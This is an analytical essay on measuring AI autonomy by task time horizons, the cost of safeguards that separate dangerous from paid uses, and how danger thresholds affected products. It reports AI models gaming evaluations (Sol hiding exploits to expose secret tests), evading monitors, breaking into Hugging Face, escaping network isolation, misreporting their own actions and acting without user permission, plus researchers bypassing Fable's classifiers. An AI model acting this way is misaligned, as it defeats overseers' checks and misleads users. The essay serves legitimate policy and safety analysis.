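Any manager can understand task length, because companies already pay for human work by the hour. Google DeepMind included a chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's site. The headline finding of OpenAI's November update on research acceleration was that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

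Forecasters use the same measure. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by year's end. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative.

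The measure could also determine when a company has to stop. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt when the 50% horizon reaches two months, because that is roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without AI. If horizons double about every 3.5 months, as the essay assumes, this might leave around two years to prepare.

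How soon the trend would reach two months of full-time work, about 340 hours, depends heavily on the starting point. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows the time to reach 340 hours, counted from the model's release in February 2026.

| Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon | If horizons double every 3.5 months | If horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
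| 5.3 hours | November 2027 | August 2029 |
| 12 hours | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 66 hours | October 2026 | June 2027 |

If the top of the interval and the faster pace are right, the industry has already crossed the line. A company would find it hard to plan products around a rule whose starting date is uncertain by almost three years.

### Why the number is hard to rely on

Cotra explains that the interval is wide because METR's set had few very long tasks, the times humans need for them were more often guesses, and the best models could already do nearly everything in the set.

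The horizons depend heavily on how the human times are measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation. But counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every 3.5 months, a 2.3-fold error would make a stopping line take effect about four months early or late, roughly the time Anthropic took to follow Opus 4.5 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

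Models also cheat on these tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated the same way. In one case, Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. That arrangement would be much harder to defend if the result could force OpenAI to stop developing its models.

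The tests are also limited in the kind of work they cover. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that all the original tasks involved software or research, and extends the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where much of the data is less robust.

METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it much harder to train models on work where success is poorly defined or slow to show, so a long time horizon on software tasks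 is weak evidence that a model could run a project that depends on judgement.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, on Naam's site, makes the most sweeping criticism. It compares benchmark horizons with AI companies' records of their own staff's work. On that work, models reached 80% success on jobs of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long.

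Some of that gap was expected. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks with a clear right answer. Companies' own records aren't neutral either, because staff choose what to delegate and someone has to estimate how long each job would have taken by hand. The essay is also making a case against forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

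A threshold based on benchmark scores would make a company stop while its agents still failed at much of the everyday work people gave them. A threshold based on real work would be reached later, and the company that wanted to continue would hold the evidence.

### What users hand over

The most detailed evidence of how people use autonomy comes from OpenAI's researchers. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks worth four to eight hours. Success also varied by the kind of job, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

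The researchers delegate a lot despite these failure rates. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A failed attempt does little harm if it is easy to spot, so an agent that succeeds half the time can be worth using.

OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to avoid losing their coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its staff. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff.

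These researchers are far from typical customers. They build the agents, don't pay for them, and do work that agents are unusually well suited to. It's also easier to say in a survey that you would give up colleagues than to do it. The low average spending of Anthropic's business users outside Claude Code suggests that most office workers still delegate little to AI. The strongest demand for autonomy comes from a small group of heavy users, mostly programmers.

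### Useful AI without agents

Two well-known proposals would restrict autonomy and leave much of the rest of AI alone. In one of them, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argued in 2025 that nobody should build systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Developers could still combine any two of these properties. For example, they could build a skilled, autonomous self-driving car that does nothing but drive, or a brilliant general research assistant that doesn't act by itself.

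The same year, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and several colleagues proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. It would build theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, stating how confident it is. It would have no goals and little ability to act on the world. It could also check agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm.

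Most consumers would lose little under either plan, because they mainly ask ChatGPT for guidance, information or help with writing, and a system that only answers could do almost all of that. Programmers would lose much more, because Claude Code and Codex could only give advice, and a person would have to run each command.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to do a job that would take a programmer three hours. If a person had to approve every step and each approval took half a minute, the approvals would take 100 minutes, so the programmer would save only 80 of the original 180 minutes.

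Replacing agents with advisers would lose the most value where agents already work well. To monitor a training run overnight with only an adviser, someone would have to ask it every ten minutes whether the run had failed. OpenAI's agents handle this kind of monitoring 79% of the time. They fail three times in four at writing serving code, so a person has to step in anyway and a good adviser would preserve more of the value.

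How much Aguirre's rule would affect products also depends on what counts as "high" autonomy. If it means working as well as an expert for weeks, buyers would lose only future products. If it means several hours of unsupervised work, the rule would cover the coding agents that made up at least an estimated 14% of Anthropic's sales in February 2026. Regulators would need a measure of autonomy to set the threshold, and time horizons are the best one available, despite the problems described above.

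Both proposals also face a practical difficulty, because customers could add autonomy themselves. METR tests a model inside a scaffold, so the horizon it measures depends on both. A customer could write a short program that asks a question-answering system for the next step, carries it out and reports back the result. The system would then work as a crude agent, though perhaps a worse one than a model trained for the job. A developer that runs the model on its own computers could look for such loops and block them, but nobody could do so once anyone can download the model.

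The two-month line would take nothing away from current customers. On the simplified curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 340 hours would have an 80% horizon of 85 hours, so buyers could have agents that finished two-week jobs four times out of five. But the proposal would halt all development, so customers would also miss later improvements unrelated to autonomy, such as more accurate medical answers or cheaper translation.

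Developers can also keep the agents and monitor them more closely. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI passed all of that on to customers, a $10 job would cost $12, and heavy users would surely rather pay that than lose their agents. The extra cost is only worthwhile if the monitors catch misconduct, and in OpenAI's tests Astra sometimes evaded them when testers told it to try.

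## Can the dangerous uses be separated from the paid ones?

Closer monitoring lets a developer keep selling agents, but limits on weapons or hacking require it to stop customers from using one part of a model's ability while selling them the rest. It can try to keep the dangerous part from forming during training, screen requests as they arrive, or sell the full model only to people it has checked. Customers lose something with each method, but much less in biology than in software.

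### What the biology thresholds name

OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry covers models that give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. Its Critical level covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do the whole engineering job without people.

Anthropic draws similar lines in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A model reaches the CB-1 level if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential, and CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons.

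Hardly any lawful customer needs help producing a known weapon, so limits on CB-1 barely affect commerce. But drug companies hire people for much the same expertise that CB-2 covers. In one of Anthropic's tests, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, work that an agricultural company might pay for. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few for firm conclusions, but Anthropic counted the exercise as the strongest evidence of CB-2 ability from any single test.

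Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, though it found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic still restricted the model's use in research biology, so the commercial limit started before the model reached the threshold.

### How much money depends on biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of the model, in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. It reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model for any reason. That puts a rough ceiling of 5% on the share of sessions that included a flagged biology question, even counting homework.

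In August the company narrowed the filter, mainly to let through health and educational questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts the reduction in biology-related switches at about 85%. If biology had accounted for the entire 5%, the remaining 15% would be

0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of sessions.

If those sessions earned the average amount and Anthropic's other models had the same mix of users, such sessions would bring in about $0.6 billion a year, or 0.75% of the company's $81 billion run rate. If professional biologists spent five times the average, the figure would be about $3 billion. The real share could be higher, because researchers who expected to be blocked may have stayed away.

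The flagged knowledge brings in little money now, but its expected future value is much larger. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sped up parts of the company's own drug-design work about tenfold, and it considers biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity. A permanent block would close off a market that the company badly wants.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

A developer could instead try to keep weapons knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models had far less knowledge of these threats and no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The difference remained after extensive further training on the removed material.

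Filtering has an advantage over unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues used unlearning to cut a model's score on hazardous biology questions from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one percentage point. But other researchers later recovered much of the knowledge that such methods had seemed to remove, so the methods probably hid it more than they erased it.

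Filtering depends on labelling documents correctly, and a mistake can leave dangerous text in or take useful text out. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues addressed this by steering the unwanted knowledge into a set of parameters that they then deleted. Their method was more robust to wrong labels than filtering, but they tested it on a tiny model trained on Wikipedia. Neither experiment shows what would happen with a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

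Filtering also targets facts, while CB-2 is about research skill. A model that can search the web can look up facts it didn't learn in training. Anthropic also found that its Mythos-class models, which it hadn't explicitly trained for the task, used general biological reasoning to beat specialised systems at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. A developer would probably have to remove a lot of ordinary biology to prevent such reasoning, which would spoil the model for medicine too.

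Filtering is therefore most promising for CB-1 and for models that anyone can download. The developer of a downloadable model can't screen requests or check customers, so the model itself has to lack the knowledge.

### Reducing hacking skill in training

Hacking skills are harder to remove because the model needs many of them to repair software. Anthropic says that while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities.

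The results look modest. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for the more capable Mythos Preview. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 improved on a range of other benchmarks, so the results are consistent with partial success. But measuring the effect of the effort would require comparing Opus 4.7 with the same model trained without it, rather than with its predecessor.

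It's equally hard to say what customers lost. Opus 4.7 scored 79.3% on finding hard-to-locate information on the web, down from 83.7% for Opus 4.6. Nothing ties that drop to the hacking experiment, and other changes in training could explain it.

Two months later Anthropic separated the uses in another way, with two versions of the same trained model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that differ only in their safeguards. This suggests that Anthropic didn't think it could remove enough hacking skill in training without unacceptable downsides. It also had a commercial reason to keep the skill, because some vetted customers wanted it.

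### What safeguard classifiers cost

To build a safeguard classifier, Anthropic writes rules for which requests to block and which to allow, produces training examples from the rules, and trains a smaller model to tell the two kinds of request apart. It then chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it.

Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking requests stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, a ratio of roughly 1 to 50.

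The extra computing and refusals reported for classifiers have fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its classifiers added 23.7% more computing and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 follow-up used about one-fortieth of the computing of a simpler design that screened every exchange in full, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. If classifiers always worked that well, customers might never notice them.

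But those systems covered a narrow set of weapons questions, while Fable 5's classifiers cover much broader subjects. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately includes a "safety margin" of requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets past the filter may reach only those requests and not the dangerous ones. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, saying the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

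### Fable 5 as a test case

Fable 5's classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). At launch, when they flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Programmers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal unless they had set up a replacement model.

The safeguards worked well against dangerous uses. When the classifiers blocked requests instead of switching them to Opus, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards without finding one, although AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test.

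The classifiers disrupted harmless uses from the start. According to Silicon Canals, a technology site, reporters found that Fable passed questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions to Opus. An infectious-disease researcher said Fable switched to Opus in new coding sessions when the only input was "Hello". The classifiers also check files, stored memory and search results that the model reads, which may explain the switch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports similar problems and says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model.

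The overlap between dangerous and paid uses is clearer in software. After a government suspension in June, Anthropic added a classifier to block a reported method of getting Fable to identify software flaws. The company found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and it described the work as routine defence. Still, it accepted that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

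In September Anthropic partly reversed course, announcing in *Made with Fable 5.1* that customers could use the new version to find software flaws but not to build exploits for them. Partly because of this change, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session. Requests for penetration testing, building exploits and searching compiled programs for weaknesses still go to an Opus model.

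The same announcement contains the best available measure of how much the safeguards hinder programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the 5.1-point gap, though some of it may be chance. The gap is larger than Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over the next model down, Claude Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. The benchmark may contain more security tasks than ordinary programming work does, in which case the safeguards would affect most programmers less.

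According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for requests it blocks before answering in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where it makes the fewest mistakes. Hacking isn't on the list, so Anthropic evidently flags more honest users by mistake there.

### Why 5% of sessions isn't 5% of revenue

A session may be one question about a recipe or a whole day of programming. Long sessions cost customers more, and they also give the classifiers more chances to flag something. If the chance of a flag at each step is *q*, the chance of at least one flag in *n* steps is

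1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If there were 900 chats of 10 steps each and 100 coding sessions of 500 steps each, and one step in 2,000 were flagged, about 0.5% of the chats and 22% of the coding sessions would have at least one flag. These roughly 27 sessions would be only 2.7% of the 1,000, but they would contain about 19% of all the steps, and so roughly 19% of what customers pay for.

Anthropic wouldn't lose all of that money. Opus 4.8 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and in Anthropic's apps the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back. If half of each flagged session remained at the time of the switch, Opus would handle about 9% of all steps and revenue would fall by just under 5%. Different assumptions would give a very different answer. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it could have sold some of the freed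 capacity to other customers.

Flags also depend on the user's work. For example, a toxicologist may see one in every session, while a translator may never see one. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development, so for those customers the share of value lost is close to 100%. Some will buy Opus and pay less, and others may go to a rival. Session counts also leave out people who never signed up.

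One safeguard affected even sessions with no flags. Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that this overrode contracts promising that Anthropic would store nothing. A bank with strict confidentiality rules might have had to avoid Fable even for writing memos. In September Anthropic restored the no-storage option for eligible customers and announced a system that would keep the data under the customer's control.

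### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction aimed at people building frontier models. It covered tasks such as preparing huge training datasets, connecting the many computers used in training, and designing AI chips. Flagged users still got answers from Fable instead of being switched to Opus, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful. The original system card, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

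Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar protections. It already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that the classifiers would stop the people most willing to break the ban. Yet it had judged Mythos 5 to be well below its own human engineers at AI research, and below its threshold for that ability. The limit on research biology also applied to a model below the relevant threshold.

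Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. A customer could pay for Fable, get a deliberately weakened answer and never learn why an experiment had failed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage", according to Silicon Canals. Others feared it would stop researchers from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

Some objections would apply even to an open restriction. Jeremy Howard, of the AI research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic's own teams kept the unrestricted model, so the limit widened their lead over independent researchers. *Behold Mythos!* compares the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own.

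Anthropic gave way within days. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Anthropic kept it, and now also runs classifiers for the same four subjects on its cheaper models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

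The objection about competition is hard to dismiss, because this safeguard protects Anthropic's business whether or not it makes anyone safer. But it affects only a tiny share of traffic, which counts in the company's favour, since stopping rivals from using Claude to write software in general would have required a much broader filter.

### Who gets the full model

Tiered access tries to separate dangerous uses from paid ones by screening users instead of requests. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026, mainly defenders of important software and infrastructure. By June, the project had 150 organisations, and they could move to Mythos 5. Two newer programmes take applications, one from security professionals and the other from life scientists. Biologists admitted to the second can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research, but the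 safeguards for other subjects still apply.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, relies more on identity checks. Individuals can verify who they are, companies can apply for whole teams, and a smaller group gets more permissive models by invitation. More people can qualify this way than through a list of chosen partners, but verifying someone's identity gives OpenAI less evidence of what they intend to do.

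Vetting keeps some sales that a general block would lose, but it excludes many legitimate customers. When Fable 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a hospital in Brazil or a security firm in Poland would have had to wait. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others at home and abroad. Small firms may also lack the time or credentials to apply. Forrester argues that the price and the approval process widened the gap between rich and poor defenders.

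A company can separate dangerous uses from paid ones more easily when it sells a finished service, because it decides which tasks the model will do. For example, Anthropic's Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.1, so its customers benefit from the stronger model without using it directly.

Developers also have a commercial interest in who qualifies for access. Toh and Jain propose in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that regulators assign the access levels. That would ease the worry that companies will shut out rivals, though a national regulator might still favour its own country's firms.

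Vetting and classifiers also cannot prevent misuse of a stolen model. Anthropic thinks a determined state with enough resources could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biology skills, for example by stealing the weights.

### How separable each ability is

The table covers models that the developer runs on its own computers.

| Ability | Verdict | What legitimate customers lose |
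|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Separable | Almost nothing, if the filter is narrow |
| Research biology | Partly separable, by vetting users | Most of the value, for scientists without access |
| Building exploits and running attacks | Partly separable | Penetration testing and some coding performance |
| Finding software flaws | Not separable on present evidence | Ordinary debugging and defensive work |
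| Frontier AI research | Separable from sales, but not from the developer's own work | Little for most customers, a lot for rival developers |
| Long-range autonomy | Not separable on present evidence | The ability to hand over long jobs |

The answer for finding flaws in code could change if classifiers became much better at identifying who owns the code. Proof of ownership would help with private code but not with public libraries, which anyone may legitimately inspect.

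For outside customers, AI research looks easy to separate from other uses, since the restricted tasks made up about 0.03% of Fable's traffic. But a developer that wants to slow its own research would have to restrict its own staff.

None of Fable's classifiers covers autonomy. A classifier can recognise a question about toxins, but a request to repair a program overnight looks the same whether or not the agent will stay within its permissions. Developers therefore have to monitor the agent while it works, after they have sold the ability to work autonomously.

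## What happened to products when a danger level was reached?

OpenAI and Anthropic have several times treated a new model as having crossed a published danger threshold. In the best-known cases they sold it anyway, with some uses blocked. Customers have lost access to whole models, but mostly for other reasons, such as a government order or a model repeatedly exceeding its instructions. The companies say little about what these limits cost them, so most of the evidence below on commercial effects is estimated or indirect.

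### Sold with safeguards, May 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the protections its policy then required for a model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it hadn't established that it did. It tightened security around the model's weights and ran classifiers that blocked a narrow set of weapons questions, with no end date. Customers could use the full model for everything else.

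OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology, and it added safeguards against misuse.

Neither limit visibly reduced sales. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from an estimated $5 billion in July 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of the year. Growth that fast could hide the loss of some biology customers, but the classifiers covered so little that any loss was probably tiny.

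GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in hacking, again as a precaution. This case was more commercially sensitive because the model was mainly used for writing software. OpenAI combined safeguards on use with tiered access for vetted security professionals. Some security testers may have gone elsewhere, but Codex's weekly users grew more than eightfold between the start of the year and early June, so the High rating didn't keep programmers away.

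### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release, the first time it had publicly judged a model too risky to release widely, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI made a similar decision in 2019, when it initially held back its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce convincing fake text.

Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking ability. It had dropped hacking from its policy in February and no longer had a published threshold for it, so the decision rested on the company's own judgement. It gave the model only to its Project Glasswing partners, to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. In the same month as this limited release, Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone else, after trying to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skill in training. The general public waited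 about two months for a model of the same class as the restricted one.

It's hard to say how much money the wait cost Anthropic. The company was growing fast while it kept its best model off the market, with its revenue run rate rising from $19 billion in March to $30 billion in April. It was also short of computing power, so selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have meant taking chips from customers who were paying for other models, and would have added less revenue than demand for Mythos suggests. Withholding the model may even have helped sales by advertising how capable it was. Fortune wrote that the stance could pay off in the long run.

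### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic ended the wait on June 9 by releasing Claude Fable 5, which customers could use for three days. Its classifiers blocked much more than Opus 4's had, and they sent flagged requests about hacking and biology to Claude Opus 4.8.

On June 12 the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, reproduces the company's announcement, which gives the time of the letter as 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison's script, which queried Fable about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm and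 instead received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8.

The order did not depend on any company threshold. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic had found in its own tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. These weaker models all stayed on sale throughout.

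Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor. But the government lifted the controls on June 30, after the company had added one classifier aimed at the reported method and left the model's abilities unchanged. That fits Anthropic's account better than the idea that Fable had reached a new level of danger, though officials may also have lifted them because the order was inconvenient.

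Anthropic was allowed to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26, and it brought Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1. Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted partners. Cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got Fable 5 back soon afterwards. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from returning users that the model was more restricted in coding than before and refused basic biology questions.

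Fable was unavailable for 18 full days. Anthropic's run rate was about $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, so $55 billion is a reasonable figure for June, and 18 days at that rate would bring in

55 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.7 billion.

If a quarter of this spending would have gone to Fable, and customers instead did the same work on Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic would have lost an eighth of the $2.7 billion, or about $0.34 billion. That is 3% of the $11.6 billion in revenue that The Business Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* gives for the second quarter. The one-quarter share is a guess, and a new model might not have won that much business in three weeks. The estimate also leaves out customers who moved to a rival and stayed there.

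Anthropic warned investors about that kind of lasting damage. Its prospectus cites the risk of "significant reputational harm" from similar future orders, whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company depends heavily on a few customers, with the five largest supplying about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

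Outsiders could see no mass departure of customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. But this count is slow to reflect losses, because it would still include a company that spent $100,000 in May and left in June.

Growth slowed in the third quarter. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions Fable's data-retention rules, which Anthropic had added as a safeguard, among several causes. So a safeguard that blocked nothing may have put off some customers for longer than the suspension did, but revenue figures can't separate the two effects.

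### Other government limits

The Fable order was the first government intervention to end general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government also required OpenAI to show it the GPT-5.6 models before general release. OpenAI began a limited release in June and opened the models to everyone in July. Most customers had to wait until then, but they kept access to the models they already had.

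In a dispute in February, the US government stopped buying from Anthropic because the company refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The president told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. No danger level was involved, so the dispute isn't counted below, but the prospectus lists it as a possible cause of "material revenue losses".

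Anthropic responded to the Fable order by asking for a common standard. Its draft scores a method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon method would have scored close to zero on the first point, since weaker models on sale could do the same. A government that adopted the draft would probably have left Fable alone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also calls for a predictable process, and discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company publishes the newsletter, sits on Amazon's board.

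### The August pauses

The limits in August applied to training. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

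Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning and stopped certain security tests because its own models had reached external computer systems during evaluations (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026).

Customers could still buy every model that had been on sale in July. A pause like this could affect them later by delaying the next model by up to two weeks, unless the company catches up. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the same quarter, but that is weak evidence of the pause's effect because the models still in training were not yet on sale.

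Incidents seem to have triggered both pauses. OpenAI's case is less clear because on August 7 it had also announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the threshold may have made the pause longer than the break-in alone would have.

### GPT-6 Astra

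OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in hacking on September 1. Two days later it began selling the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and programmers over the following days. Twenty-seven days had passed since the August warning.

A Critical rating formally calls for a halt, but OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough. The limits customers noticed were the same kind as for GPT-5.3-Codex. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of approved testers can use the full ability. Customers who wanted Astra for programming, spreadsheets or research were affected when the safeguards flagged harmless requests by mistake.

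The effect on revenue is unclear. Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of OpenAI's record third quarter, and the company cut prices during the same period.

### September's pause and the model that never came out

On September 20, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to isolate it from the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), which takes the dates from a safety document that OpenAI published in November. The company resumed only after cutting the models' access to the internet.

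While that pause was under way, OpenAI cancelled a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) names two tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether it truthfully reported what it had done. In the other, it sometimes carried on without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools, even when that could be unsafe.

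OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved while working alone, not because it reached a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was rated Critical in hacking. Buyers of agents also care about how a model behaves while working alone. A company that uses an agent to tidy up its files doesn't want it to sign in to an outside service without asking. The limit therefore partly served customers as well as safety, and OpenAI might have lost business by releasing the model.

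Customers kept access to GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's smaller Sol models. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Buyers of its top model waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

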